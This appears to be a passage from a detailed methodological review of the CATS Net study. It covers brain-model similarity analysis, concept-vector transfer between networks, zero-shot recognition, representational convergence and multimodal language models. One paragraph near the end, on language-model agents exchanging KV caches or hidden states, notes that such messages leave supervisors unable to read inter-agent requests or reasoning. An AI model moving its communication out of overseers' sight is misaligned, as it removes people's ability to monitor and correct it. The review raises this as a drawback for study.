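### How high could the correlations go?

Even a perfect model would fall short of 1, because a person's brain response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next. The noise ceiling estimates the correlation that network and brain would reach if they arranged the objects identically and differed only through noise. It depends on the *reliability* of each matrix, meaning the share of its variation that isn't noise. For a person with reliability rel_s and a network with reliability rel_m, the ceiling is

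√(rel_s × rel_m),

which the team averaged over the 26 people. With reliabilities of 0.1 and 0.625, for example, it is √0.0625 = 0.25. The network has a reliability too because each random start leaves its own accidents in the concept space.

Some studies instead use the correlation between different people's scans as the ceiling. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) warns that this can set the ceiling too low because both scans are noisy, a problem Chen and colleagues avoid. For example, if each person's matrix has a reliability of 0.1, the matrices of two people who arrange the objects identically will correlate at only 0.1, but a noise-free model with the right arrangement would correlate at √0.1, or about 0.32, with either matrix.

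Their formula seems to contain a different error. To estimate a person's reliability, they square the correlation between that person's matrix and the average of the others, then apply a correction. For the networks they don't square the correlation, which makes the reliability too high. If any two networks correlated at 0.4, the printed method would give a network reliability of about 0.62 instead of 0.4, and a ceiling nearly a quarter too high. The error would then make the team's result look weaker than it is, because the concept vectors would reach about 20 per cent of the true ceiling instead of 16.

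A share of 16 per cent is still small, and it slightly overstates the network's match to the brain because it compares correlations. The variation explained is proportional to the square of the correlation, so the concept vectors account for less than 3 per cent of the variation a perfect model could explain in the VOTC. For the CA1 gates and the semantic-control network, the figure is below 1 per cent.

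However, small correlations are usual when researchers compare a model with one person's scans at a time. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports correlations below 0.10 even in V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, and attributes this partly to the scanner's coarse resolution. Averaging the people's matrices first would give higher correlations. If any two people's matrices correlated at 0.1, a correlation of 0.04 between the model and each person would rise to about 0.11 with the average of all 26.

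SPOSE49 is the best benchmark for judging the size of CATS Net's correlation with the VOTC. Although SPOSE49 was built from people's own choices, its correlation with the VOTC in these 26 people was only 0.056. CATS Net's vectors reached about 70 per cent of that, which is respectable for a model that used no human similarity judgements. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they treated the backbone's features the same way for both.

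### What the backbone contributed

Ordinary ResNet50, the team's other baseline, scored 0.007. The concept vectors appear to improve greatly on the features they came from, but weighting may explain some of the gain. A dissimilarity matrix built from 2,048 features weights them all equally. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, note that researchers usually have to weight a network's features before they match brain responses well. Learning 20 numbers that work through gates is one way to do this. The team could have tried a simpler way, such as compressing the same features to 20 numbers with a standard statistical method. If those numbers also scored 0.04, CATS Net's design would explain little of the match.

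For the VOTC, Chen and colleagues used a *partial correlation*, which removes whatever the network and the brain both share with the backbone. With N for the network's matrix, B for the brain's and F for the matrix of backbone features, it is

(r_NB − r_NF × r_BF) / √((1 − r_NF²)(1 − r_BF²)).

If r_BF is 0.007, as the ResNet50 baseline suggests, there was almost nothing to remove. Even a correlation of 0.5 between the vectors and the features would lower the numerator by only 0.0035. So the match with the VOTC doesn't simply repeat a match the backbone already had.

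It could still come from simple visual properties. The team describes this step as controlling for low-level visual features, but apparently used the backbone's final features, which respond to complex patterns. Removing the effect of outline, size or colour would require separate matrices, made from the pixels or from an early layer. These properties matter because the team's VOTC extends to the occipital pole at the back of the brain, where early visual processing takes place. Two long, thin objects on white backgrounds might produce similar responses there whatever they are.

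### Would it hold for other people?

The correlation of 0.04 has a t value of 9.27, meaning that it lies more than nine standard errors above zero. The standard error measures how much the result varies among the 30 networks, which were all compared with the same 26 people. Any peculiarity in those people's scans therefore affects every comparison. The test shows that the match recurs when someone trains the network again, but it doesn't show that the match would recur in other people. Training 300 networks would raise the t value to about 29 without adding any people.

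In *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space*, Cox, Rogers and colleagues (2024) describe the usual practice, which is to calculate a correlation for each participant and test whether these correlations are reliably above zero. Nili and colleagues also treat participants as the sample, but shuffle the picture labels when there are too few, as in one of their data sets, which had four. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) analysed each participant separately and used 1,000 shuffles.

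The pictures are a sample as well. Schütt and colleagues point out that researchers usually want conclusions about objects in general, and that a result will vary with the objects they happen to choose. They split the variance of a result over repeated experiments into

σ² ≈ σ²_people + σ²_pictures + σ²_noise.

The spread among 30 networks doesn't estimate any of these terms. To estimate the second, researchers can repeatedly draw a new set of pictures from the original set, with some repeated and others left out, and measure how much the result changes. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) did this 1,000 times with 720 pictures. That study also had to exclude pairs of pictures from the same scanning run, because each run affects the data in its own way. The Beijing experiment avoids this problem because every run contained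 all 95 objects.

The VOTC result would probably be statistically significant in a test across people. If the 26 individual correlations had a standard deviation of 0.05, their average would have a standard error of about 0.01, and the observed average of 0.04 would be clearly above zero. The gap of 0.01 between the semantic-control and multiple-demand networks is much less certain, because with the same spread it would be only one standard error. The scans are public, so anyone who trains a set of CATS Nets can check.

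### Control without a change of task

A more basic problem with the comparison to the semantic-control network is that the task in the scanner probably required little semantic control. Participants only named pictures. Naming a cat is a very well-practised task, and Lambon Ralph and colleagues argue that such tasks need little semantic control. For the map that Chen and colleagues used, Jackson included only studies that varied how much control a task required, and excluded those that only compared kinds of object, such as animals and tools. The Beijing experiment varied only the objects, so it would not have met these criteria.

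Some objects are harder to name than others, and this alone could produce a correlation. Animals tend to resemble one another more than artefacts do, so people confuse them more easily. If naming animals takes slightly more control, the control regions will respond differently to animals and artefacts. CATS Net's gates probably also differ between the two, because animals and artefacts look different. Pairs of one animal and one artefact make up 45 per cent of the 4,465 pairs, which is enough for this distinction alone to produce a positive correlation.

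Cox and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated brain data for 100 items, half of them animate. They compared the data with a detailed matrix of how similar the items are in meaning. A simulated region that registered only whether an item was animate correlated robustly with the detailed matrix, even when they added a lot of noise. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in the VOTC by also analysing animals, small artefacts and large artefacts separately, though they give no correlations for the three groups. They report no such check for the control network.

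They also left out the backbone correction here, reasoning that control regions regulate access to knowledge and don't represent what things look like. But the gates depend entirely on the concept vector, which was learned from pictures, so any visual similarity between two objects can carry over into their gates. They could usefully have reported how well the concept vectors matched the control network under the same rules. If that match was also 0.02, nothing would link the control network to the CA module in particular.

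A search of the whole brain raises similar doubts. The team moved a 10-millimetre-radius sphere through the brain and repeated the comparison at every position. The concept vectors matched the VOTC on both sides. The CA1 gates matched the left frontal and inner frontal areas on Jackson's map, and part of the left fusiform gyrus, which the map just touches. But they also matched the inferior parietal lobes on both sides, where Jackson found no sign of semantic control. Researchers disagree about this region, and Ambrosini, Benavides-Varela and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, still count it as part of the control network. The gates also matched the left lateral occipital complex, a visual area, as one would expect if visual similarity had carried over. Jackson notes that the inner frontal area probably has a general role and is important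 in producing speech, and these participants were speaking.

The CA module and semantic control would still function differently even if the correlation were much higher. Semantic control changes which properties of the same knife matter from one moment to the next, as in the sandwich example. In CATS Net, the vector for "knife" always produces the same gates, whether someone wants to cut or to scoop. The CA module selects what to look for in a picture, which is more like searching a crowd for a friend's face than using a knife as a spoon.

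### Similar arrangements from different machinery

RSA compares arrangements of objects, and different processes can produce the same arrangement. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built two systems that transform their inputs by different formulas, one based on the distance between points and the other on the angle between them. The two systems' arrangements were highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles but only weakly correlated for dogs and aeroplanes, so the score depended on which objects the researchers chose. They also warn that statistical corrections for known confounds, like the one for the backbone, may not prevent false conclusions.

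Conversely, two equally good codes can have quite different similarity matrices. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four model neurons that together encode a compass direction. Each responds most to its own preferred direction, and these preferences are spaced 90 degrees apart. If all four preferences are turned by the same angle φ, the direction can still be recovered perfectly. But the measured similarity between north and east is sin φ × cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees.

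*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows when RSA reliably indicates what a network does. In the simple networks it analyses, RSA is reliable only when some constraint forces networks with the same function to arrange their representations in the same way. CATS Net's task imposes no such constraint, because networks with frozen random codes answered almost as accurately as those with learned vectors. Another CATS Net could therefore perform the task equally well but match the VOTC much better or much worse.

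Without an untrained network for comparison, we also can't tell whether the network's training produced the match. In the V1 study, a network with random weights matched the brain better than one trained by backpropagation. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks can become aligned with people even when they are trained to make only very crude distinctions. Chen and colleagues could have used the networks they trained with frozen random codes as a control, by fitting vectors for the 95 objects in those networks and repeating the comparison. A score near 0.04 would mean that learning the original concept vectors had added nothing to the match with the brain.

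### Fourteen networks out of thirty

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the 14 "high-consensus" networks, which had matched Binder65 better than the other 16, also matched the brain better. In the VOTC, they scored 0.02 higher, a statistically significant difference across networks. The overall average implies scores of about 0.05 for the high-consensus group and 0.03 for the others.

The team used *k-means* to sort the 30 networks into two groups. This method divides items into however many groups the user requests, so it would have returned two even if there were no natural division between the networks. The team reports no comparison with one, three or four groups, which might have shown whether two was the right number. The paper calls one group's pattern dominant, though only 14 of the 30 networks share it.

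The team didn't need to group the networks and could instead have plotted each network's average correlation with the other 29 against its match with the VOTC. The plot would most likely slope steadily upward, but, as with Binder65, differences in random variation among the networks could be enough to explain this. The networks also had the same backbone, photographs and labels, so their agreement is not the independent convergence that the team's comparison with evolution requires.

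### A direct test of gating

To test whether the brain uses gating, an experiment has to change the concept while keeping the picture the same, then compare the brain's responses to the picture. It could use CATS Net's own task, in which a person in the scanner would read a word such as "apple", wait a few seconds, see a picture and answer Yes or No. Each picture would appear several times, after different words. *Top-down modulation of visual action perception* used a similar design, in which people watched the same eight videos under three different tasks.

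Gating predicts that the word multiplies the response to the picture. If x is a voxel's usual response to picture p, its response after word w should be

g(w) × x(p),

where g is the gate for that word. The obvious alternative is that the word adds or subtracts a fixed amount a, giving x(p) + a(w). Take a voxel that normally responds with 4 to one picture and 2 to another. A gate of 0.5 lowers these to 2 and 1, so the stronger response loses more. Subtracting 1 lowers them to 3 and 1, the same loss for both. With enough pictures, the two patterns are easy to tell apart. Voxels pool many nerve cells, which would blur the effect of gates on individual cells, so a negative result would count for less than a positive one.

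The pause between word and picture allows a second test. The CA module calculates its gates from the concept alone, so if the semantic-control network does the same job, its activity during the pause should predict which VOTC voxels respond more strongly and which more weakly when the picture appears. The researchers could also vary the difficulty, for instance by following "apple" with a pear on some trials and a lorry on others. CATS Net's gates are identical in both cases, but the theory of semantic control predicts more control activity for the pear, the harder case. Chiou, Humphreys and colleagues tested a related prediction in *Controlled semantic cognition relies upon dynamic and flexible interactions* (2018), that harder tasks increase communication between the control and knowledge systems. If control activity rose for the pear, the CA module would lack something that the brain's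 control system has.

Correlation alone can't show that the control regions cause the change in the VOTC. Researchers can briefly disrupt a small area of the brain with magnetic pulses, and *Charting the effects of TMS with fMRI* combined this with scanning to study the semantic-control network. If the left frontal area in this experiment is the source of the gates, pulses there should reduce the word's effect on the VOTC more than pulses to an unrelated area do. If they made no difference, that frontal area would probably not be the source, however well its activity correlated with the CA module.

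## Can one network teach another by sending a vector?

One network can teach another this way to a limited extent. Chen and colleagues trained a teacher network on all 100 CIFAR-100 categories and a student network on 99 of them. They gave the student a translated copy of the teacher's vector for the missing category. Without any change to its weights, the student answered Yes/No questions about that category correctly 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the student might have done nearly as well with its own vector for a similar category, such as "pear" in place of "apple", and the team doesn't report testing this.

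The experiment ran 100 times, with a new pair of networks and a different missing category each time. The teacher and student trained separately from different random starts, so their vectors differed even for the 99 categories they shared.

The translation module is a separate network that bridges this difference. It has 20 inputs, ten hidden layers of 500 units and 20 outputs. For each shared category, the team supplied 97 teacher vectors: the original and the 96 extra ones from the frozen search. Training brought the module's output T(**t**) for each teacher vector **t** closer to the student's one vector **s** for the same category, by reducing the mean squared error

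(1/20) |T(**t**) − **s**|².

A two-dimensional concept space shows how this could work. Suppose the teacher has "bus" at (1, 0) and "pear" at (0, 1), while the student has "bus" at (0, 1) and "pear" at (−1, 0). A quarter turn, which moves any point (x, y) to (−y, x), maps both of the teacher's vectors onto the student's. If the teacher's "apple" is at (0.2, 0.9), the same turn puts it at (−0.9, 0.2), near the student's "pear". The student can recognise apples there only if the turn is also right for "apple", which wasn't used to find it, and if the student's CA module produces useful gates at a point where it has never had a vector.

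The real module learned from 9,603 teacher vectors, but these had only 99 different targets. It has about 2.27 million connection weights, almost five times as many as the CA and TS modules together. A network that large could learn to detect which of the 99 categories a vector belongs to and output the student's vector for that category, without learning a general rule like the quarter turn. Given "apple", it would then return something close to "pear", or a blend of several fruits. The team switched off 30 per cent of the hidden units at random during training, which discourages memorising but doesn't prevent it. A linear map, which has only 420 adjustable numbers, would be a useful comparison. If it worked equally well, the two concept spaces would differ by little more than turning, stretching and shifting.

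### What 73 per cent means

The average was 0.729, with a standard deviation of 0.078 across the 100 categories. The standard error is therefore about 0.008, so luck can't explain a result this far above 0.5.

The student would still be poor at finding apples. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test pictures, and 100 of them show apples. If the student is right 73 per cent of the time both on apples and on everything else, it finds 73 apples and wrongly accepts about 2,670 other pictures, so fewer than 3 per cent of its Yes answers are correct.

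Chen and colleagues don't report how accurate the students were on the 99 categories they had learned from pictures, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost in translation. The closest available figures are for SEA-net, which used a smaller backbone and scored 0.69 to 0.92 on categories it had learned directly. By that rough standard, an average translated concept works about as well as the weaker concepts a network learns directly.

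### Recognition without examples

In this kind of task, called *zero-shot recognition*, a network has to recognise a category from some description of it, without having trained on pictures of that category. *DeViSE* (2013), by Frome, Corrado and colleagues, describes an early system from Google. They started with an image network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and with word vectors calculated from 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia. They then retrained the image network so that, for example, a photograph of a tiger shark would produce the word vector for "tiger shark". Given a photograph of something new, the network still produces a vector, and the nearest word vector supplies the label. The word vectors cover far more than 1,000 things, so the label can be for a category the network never saw in training.

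DeViSE's first choice among 1,589 new labels was right 6.0 per cent of the time, about 95 times as often as guessing. When Frome and colleagues added the 1,000 labels the network had trained on, the figure fell to 0.8 per cent, because the network tended to choose those labels.

They also tried random vectors in place of word vectors. These did almost as well on known categories, with 52.4 per cent correct against 53.2, but much worse on new ones. As with CATS Net's frozen random codes, accuracy on known categories doesn't show that the vectors carry meaning. The teacher–student experiment is better evidence, because if the teacher's vectors had been arbitrary labels, no module could have learned from 99 of them where to place the hundredth, and the students would have averaged about 0.5.

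The vectors therefore carry some information about how categories relate. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that separate networks share a "common lexical-semantic structure". The experiment does not support "lexical", since the networks exchanged no words. The shared structure may also be purely visual, because teacher and student used the same backbone and trained on the same photographs of the 99 categories.

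### A pear for an apple

Every category in the test was closely related to some of the other 99. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* groups apples with mushrooms, oranges, pears and sweet peppers, so a student network trained without "apple" had still learned the other four.

Suppose the student's own "pear" vector accepts 55 per cent of apples, because apples look like pears, and 10 per cent of all other pictures. As a stand-in for "apple", it would score (0.55 + 0.90)/2 = 0.725, almost exactly the average in the experiment. Accepting nearly every pear would barely lower the score, since only about one in 99 of the other pictures shows a pear. These percentages are invented, but the example shows that a score of 0.73 doesn't require a concept of an apple.

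The team could easily make the missing comparison by finding each withheld category's nearest neighbour in the teacher's concept space and testing the student's own vector for that neighbour on the same pictures. If the category were apples and its neighbour pears, this would be like sending the student the word "pear", with no vector and no translation module. If the translated vectors scored clearly higher, they would contain information about apples beyond their likeness to pears. If the scores were equal, the translation module might only be looking up a neighbour.

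The main text of the 2026 paper compares the result only with guessing. In 2023 Chen and colleagues ran almost the same experiment with SEA-net and one control, in which the student received random vectors drawn from the same range as its own. The control shows that it matters which vector the student gets, but it doesn't test the neighbour explanation, because a random vector is unlikely to land near "pear".

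Frome and colleagues made such a comparison. They took an ordinary classifier, which could name only the 1,000 known categories, and gave it partial credit for labels close to the right one in ImageNet's hierarchy of categories. On the new categories most similar to the known ones, the classifier scored 0.236 and DeViSE scored 0.204 when each had two guesses. DeViSE did better with five or more guesses. A system that names only known categories can therefore be hard to beat when the new categories are closely related to them.

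A stricter version of the teacher–student experiment would withhold all five categories in a group from the student, so it would have to recognise an apple without having learned any other fruit. A second test would try the "apple" vector on equal numbers of apples and pears, where a vector that only detected pears would score below 0.5.

### Words and human judgements as messages

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the network could use vectors that came from people, without a teacher or translation module. They trained a network on 99 categories, using the word vector for each category's name as its fixed concept vector, then gave it the word vector for the remaining category. In a similar test, they used vectors from SPOSE49, whose 49 dimensions describe people's odd-one-out choices.

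| Vector for the missing category | Pictures | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from a teacher | CIFAR-100 | 0.729 | 0.078 |
| Word vector of its name | CIFAR-100 | 0.747 | 0.093 |
| SPOSE49 | THINGS | 0.697 | 0.158 |

Word vectors did at least as well as the teacher's vectors. The gap of 0.018 is about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of results are independent, so it could be chance. The teacher had trained on 500 photographs of apples, whereas the word vector for "apple" came from text alone. The team calls the word vectors Word2Vec, but they came from fastText, a related program. It is impressive that a 20-number summary of how people use a word can set up a working picture detector.

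The teacher's vectors may still contain more about apples than the word vectors do. The network in the word test had trained on word vectors from the start, while the student received a vector that had passed through an imperfect translation. A fairer comparison would train a student directly on the teacher's 99 vectors, held fixed, and then give it the hundredth. Without the translation module, the comparison would depend only on the quality of the vectors.

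In the SEA-net experiments, the categories that did well with translated vectors also tended to do well with word vectors. Translated vectors also did best on categories that the network could learn from two photographs with its weights frozen. Chen and colleagues attribute these patterns to a common semantic structure. The same patterns would also arise if some categories are easier for a network that has already learned closely related ones, whatever the source of the vector.

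The SPOSE49 result doesn't belong in a ranking with the other two. The main text describes it as a repeat of the word-vector experiment, but a supplementary figure shows it used 100 random categories from the 1,854 in THINGS, the collection behind SPOSE49. The results vary twice as much as those for translated vectors. If they follow a bell curve, about one category in ten scored no better than guessing. Some of this spread may be noise, since THINGS has only about 14 pictures per category, compared with 100 test pictures per category in CIFAR-100. The team calls the performance "comparable", which is fair for the average but leaves out how unreliable it was across categories.

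### The backbone had already seen apples

The student itself had no apples in its training, but its backbone did. One of ImageNet's 1,000 categories is the Granny Smith apple.

This kind of overlap is common. The first seven entries in WekaDeeplearning4j's *IMAGENET 1000 Class List* include a goldfish, three sharks and two rays, and CIFAR-100 has categories for aquarium fish, sharks and rays. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compares the full collections and finds that 61 of CIFAR-100's 100 categories correspond to at least one ImageNet category. So in most of the 100 runs, the backbone had already learned useful features for the "unknown" category from labelled examples.

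The effect on zero-shot scores can be large. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), a comparison of many methods, found that six of the ten test animals in a popular benchmark were among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including the chimpanzee and the leopard, which are also in CIFAR-100. When the researchers chose new test animals that were not in ImageNet, DeViSE's accuracy fell from 72.9 to 54.2 per cent, and all 13 methods they tested fell by between 9 and 28 points. Overlap seems to have caused much of the drop, though the new animals might also have been harder to recognise. On a benchmark of birds, where only one of the 50 original test categories was in ImageNet, the same change lowered DeViSE's accuracy by little more than a point.

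The inflation may be smaller for CATS Net, because CIFAR-100's pictures are tiny and blurred compared with ImageNet's. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* reports a test of an ImageNet classifier on CIFAR-100, with each ImageNet category standing for the CIFAR-100 category it fitted best. The classifier was right only 34.6 per cent of the time. A new final layer, trained on CIFAR-100 labels but using the same features, reached 76.9 per cent. CATS Net uses the backbone's features, which carry over well to these pictures even though its ready-made categories do not.

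The team could estimate the effect of the overlap from its existing results by comparing the average for the 61 overlapping categories with that for the other 39. If the averages were similar, the overlap would matter little. Training a new backbone without the overlapping categories would address the problem more directly but take more computing. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) removed 389 ImageNet categories that resembled anything in its test collections, which included CIFAR-100, and trained an image network on the remaining 611.

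### How alike are teacher and student?

The translation module can succeed only if the two concept spaces have something in common. Chen and colleagues measured this by correlating each teacher's dissimilarity matrix with its student's. They report a correlation of 0.35 over the 100 pairs (t = 3.83).

The two numbers are hard to reconcile. In a plain test of whether an average differs from zero,

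t = mean / (SD / √n),

so the standard deviation would have to be 0.35 × 10 / 3.83, or about 0.91. No correlation can lie outside the range from −1 to 1, and the largest standard deviation possible with a mean of 0.35 is

√((1 − 0.35)(1 + 0.35)) = 0.94.

The spread could come this close to the limit only if about two thirds of the pairs had almost identical arrangements and the rest had almost exactly opposite ones. That is not believable for networks with the same backbone and photographs. The paper's effect size of 0.38 implies the same spread, so a misprint in the t value alone can't explain it.

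The team may have run a different test from the one the text suggests, or the average may be wrong. A mean of 0.035 with a standard deviation of 0.09 would give the same t value. That mean would also fit the ImageNet networks, whose matrices seem to correlate with one another at only about 0.02 or 0.03.

The translation module provides some evidence for the printed 0.35. The team correlated the arrangement of the 100 concepts at each of the module's layers with their arrangement at the input. The correlation falls from 0.93 near the start to 0.29 at the output. Training pushes the module's output towards the student's vectors, so the output arrangement should resemble the student's, however different the teacher's is. If the module has learned its task well, the 0.29 is roughly the similarity between teacher and student. The true similarity may be lower if the module has learned the task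 only partly, because its output may then keep more of the teacher's arrangement. Chen and colleagues interpret the fall in correlation differently, as controlled compression that preserves meaning.

Recalculating the 100 separate correlations would settle which test the team ran. The journal's source data or the team's public code should also show this.

### Do separately trained models converge?

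The team's networks are one case of a wider puzzle about how similarly AI models represent the world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, this should happen even when models differ in design or training data, or when one learns from pictures and another from text. The name alludes to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

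If the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, translating between models would be easy. *Relative representations*, a method by Moschella and colleagues, rely on a similar assumption. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) lists them among the forerunners of today's systems. The method describes each item by its similarity to a fixed set of shared items called anchors,

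r(**x**) = (sim(**x**, **a**₁), …, sim(**x**, **a**ₖ)),

where sim is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors. With "bus" and "pear" as anchors in the two-dimensional example, the teacher's "apple" at (0.2, 0.9) becomes (0.22, 0.98). The student's version at (−0.9, 0.2) also becomes (0.22, 0.98), because turning the whole space leaves every angle the same. Two CATS Nets could use their 99 shared categories as anchors. The teacher would send 99 similarities instead of 20 coordinates, and a search could find the point in the student's space that fits them best. The method fails to the extent that the angles differ, which makes it a direct test of how much structure the networks share.

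Critics doubt that models agree as closely as early results suggested. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives two reasons why similarity scores are too high. Unrelated models tend to score higher by chance when they have more features per item. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose from. The study corrects for both by shuffling the items in one model many times and measuring how high the scores rise by chance.

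After this correction, most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared. Models still increasingly match on which items are nearest to a given item, but not on how far away those items are. The critics call their weaker version the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models that matched on every distance would also match on neighbours.

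The distinction helps make sense of CATS Net. A dissimilarity matrix covers all pairs of items, and most pairs are far apart, so teacher and student could have a low correlation and still both place "apple" near "pear". Such local agreement might be enough for a transferred vector to work. A direct measure would be the share of each category's five nearest neighbours that teacher and student have in common, compared with the share after shuffling. Even a high score would be weak evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, because the team's networks are so alike.

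### Many networks, one vocabulary

Chen and colleagues suggest that agents could form concepts independently and align them afterwards through a "shared symbolic interface", which might lead to scalable collective intelligence. They contrast this with systems whose agents develop signals by training together and must be retrained jointly whenever something changes.

The experiment supports part of this. The teacher and student trained separately, and once the module worked, passing on a new concept took only 20 numbers. But setting up the module required collecting vectors from both networks for 99 categories and matching them by name, so it depended on human labels. Communication also ran in only one direction, between two networks, with one new concept at a time.

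In the team's 2023 design, every agent would have one module to translate its vectors into a common code and another to translate them back. Ten agents would need 20 modules, compared with 90 if each pair needed a module in each direction. In the experiment, the team simplified this by treating the teacher's vectors as the common code, so they had only one module to train. Whether errors would build up as a concept passed from one network to the next remains untested.

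### Language models that skip the words

Researchers are trying something similar with language models. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) notes that all deployed systems of language-model agents, which are programs that carry out tasks and often work together, currently use text for communication between agents. The sender has to put its results into words, and the receiver has to process those words from the beginning.

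A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes vectors that it could send to another model instead. An *embedding* is the vector that represents a token when it enters the model. A *hidden state* is the vector a layer produces for that token. The *KV cache* stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every attention layer, and the model uses them each time it produces another token.

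All of these can hold far more information than a word. If a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, choosing one conveys at most 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, though the useful content may be much smaller. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method that shortens the KV cache to 10 to 20 per cent of its positions before sending it.

Interlat, from *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), sends the last layer's hidden state for each token the first agent generates as it composes its message. A small adapter network processes these vectors, and the second agent receives them in place of the words. Other systems send the KV cache. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins the sender's cache to the receiver's instructions and renumbers the token positions, so that the receiver can continue as if it had processed everything itself. This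 works when both agents have the same weights and encode token positions the same way.

Different models need a translator, as two CATS Nets do. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses a learned transformation that turns the sender's cache into one the receiver can use. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* describes StateBridge, which uses an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection) found without training. If two large language models can communicate through a map as simple as the quarter turn in the earlier example, CATS Net's 2.27 million weights may be far more than the task requires.

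Results conflict on whether internal messages work better than text. According to *KVMARK*, they consistently give higher accuracy in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming, without extra training. But *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which internal messages matched text but never beat it. It also cites an audit by Zhang and Emu, who found that a team's overall accuracy doesn't reveal how much the internal message contributed. The receiving agent may be solving the problem largely by itself. One way to check is to swap in a message about a different problem and see whether accuracy falls. The equivalent test for CATS Net would be to send the vector for "pear" in place of the one for "apple".

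The main drawback is that people can't read the messages. With text, a supervisor can open the log and see what one agent asked another to do. In the systems that *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) studies, the sender also reasons in vectors that have no corresponding tokens, so people can't read its reasoning either. Without text, even detecting that someone has altered a message takes special tools, and *KVMARK* proposes a hidden watermark for this. An attacker could still reconstruct sensitive information from the unreadable caches, and *KVMARK* mentions a system called LCGuard that alters them before sending to prevent this.

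A CATS Net vector is as unreadable at first sight as a KV cache, but much easier to check. It is used only to get a Yes or No for each image, so anyone with the receiving network can test the vector on a few thousand labelled photographs and see which ones get a Yes. A KV cache has no comparably simple test, because its effect depends on what the receiver is asked to do next.

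## Does forming concepts need language, and can language models do it?

Language models group familiar objects much as people do, and researchers can teach one a new concept from examples without changing the rest of the model. Neither fact fits well with the contrast the team and the press drew between these models and CATS Net. Chen and colleagues write that multimodal language models, which process pictures as well as text, "rely on pre-existing language symbols" and do not model how a concept first forms from the senses. In March 2026 Xinhua went further and called language models "incapable of spontaneously generating new concepts" from experience.

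Nine months earlier, the same agency had reported nearly the opposite. Xinhua's *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025), about another study from the Institute of Automation, opens by saying that multimodal LLMs "can spontaneously develop" human-like concepts of objects. Both reports could be right, because having human-like concepts is different from being able to form new ones. Whether the concepts are tied to perception is a third question, and a model could do well on one of the three without doing well on the others.

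### Are a language model's concepts like ours?

The study behind the 2025 report is *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in June 2025. The researchers gave two language models the odd-one-out task that produced SPOSE49. ChatGPT-3.5 received names and short definitions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The corresponding author, Huiguang He, works at the same institute as Shan Yu.

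Each model made about 4.7 million choices among 1,854 objects, on the same triplets that people had answered. Du and colleagues used the method behind SPOSE49 to fit a list of 66 numbers to every object from the models' choices, and did the same with the human answers.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of predicted with measured similarity, 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
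| New choices predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Most that any prediction could get right | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects sorted into the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

The first three rows compare each list of numbers with choices from the same source. They show that the models chose in an orderly way, which a system quite unlike a person could also do. The last row is more informative because people drew up the 18 categories, and guessing would get only about 10 per cent right.

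The best evidence that the language models resemble people comes from comparing individual dimensions. Of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. With 1,854 objects, the best match among 66 unrelated dimensions should rarely reach a correlation of even 0.1, so this result is much firmer than the team's attempt to name CATS Net's dimensions.

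The models differed from people mainly in how they used appearance. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the 66 human dimensions, including white, red, black and orange. Neither model had a dimension for red or black. Instead, the models divided things into narrower categories. ChatGPT separated frozen treats from hot drinks, and livestock from wild animals, where people used broader groups.

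Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. Nobody had collected odd-one-out choices for these scenes, so the team fitted a separate program to estimate each scene's value on every dimension. In a search of the whole brain, ChatGPT's dimensions matched the scans about 60 per cent as well as the human dimensions did, and Gemini's about 85 per cent as well. But some of the match may have come from the separate program, since it processed the scenes and ChatGPT did not.

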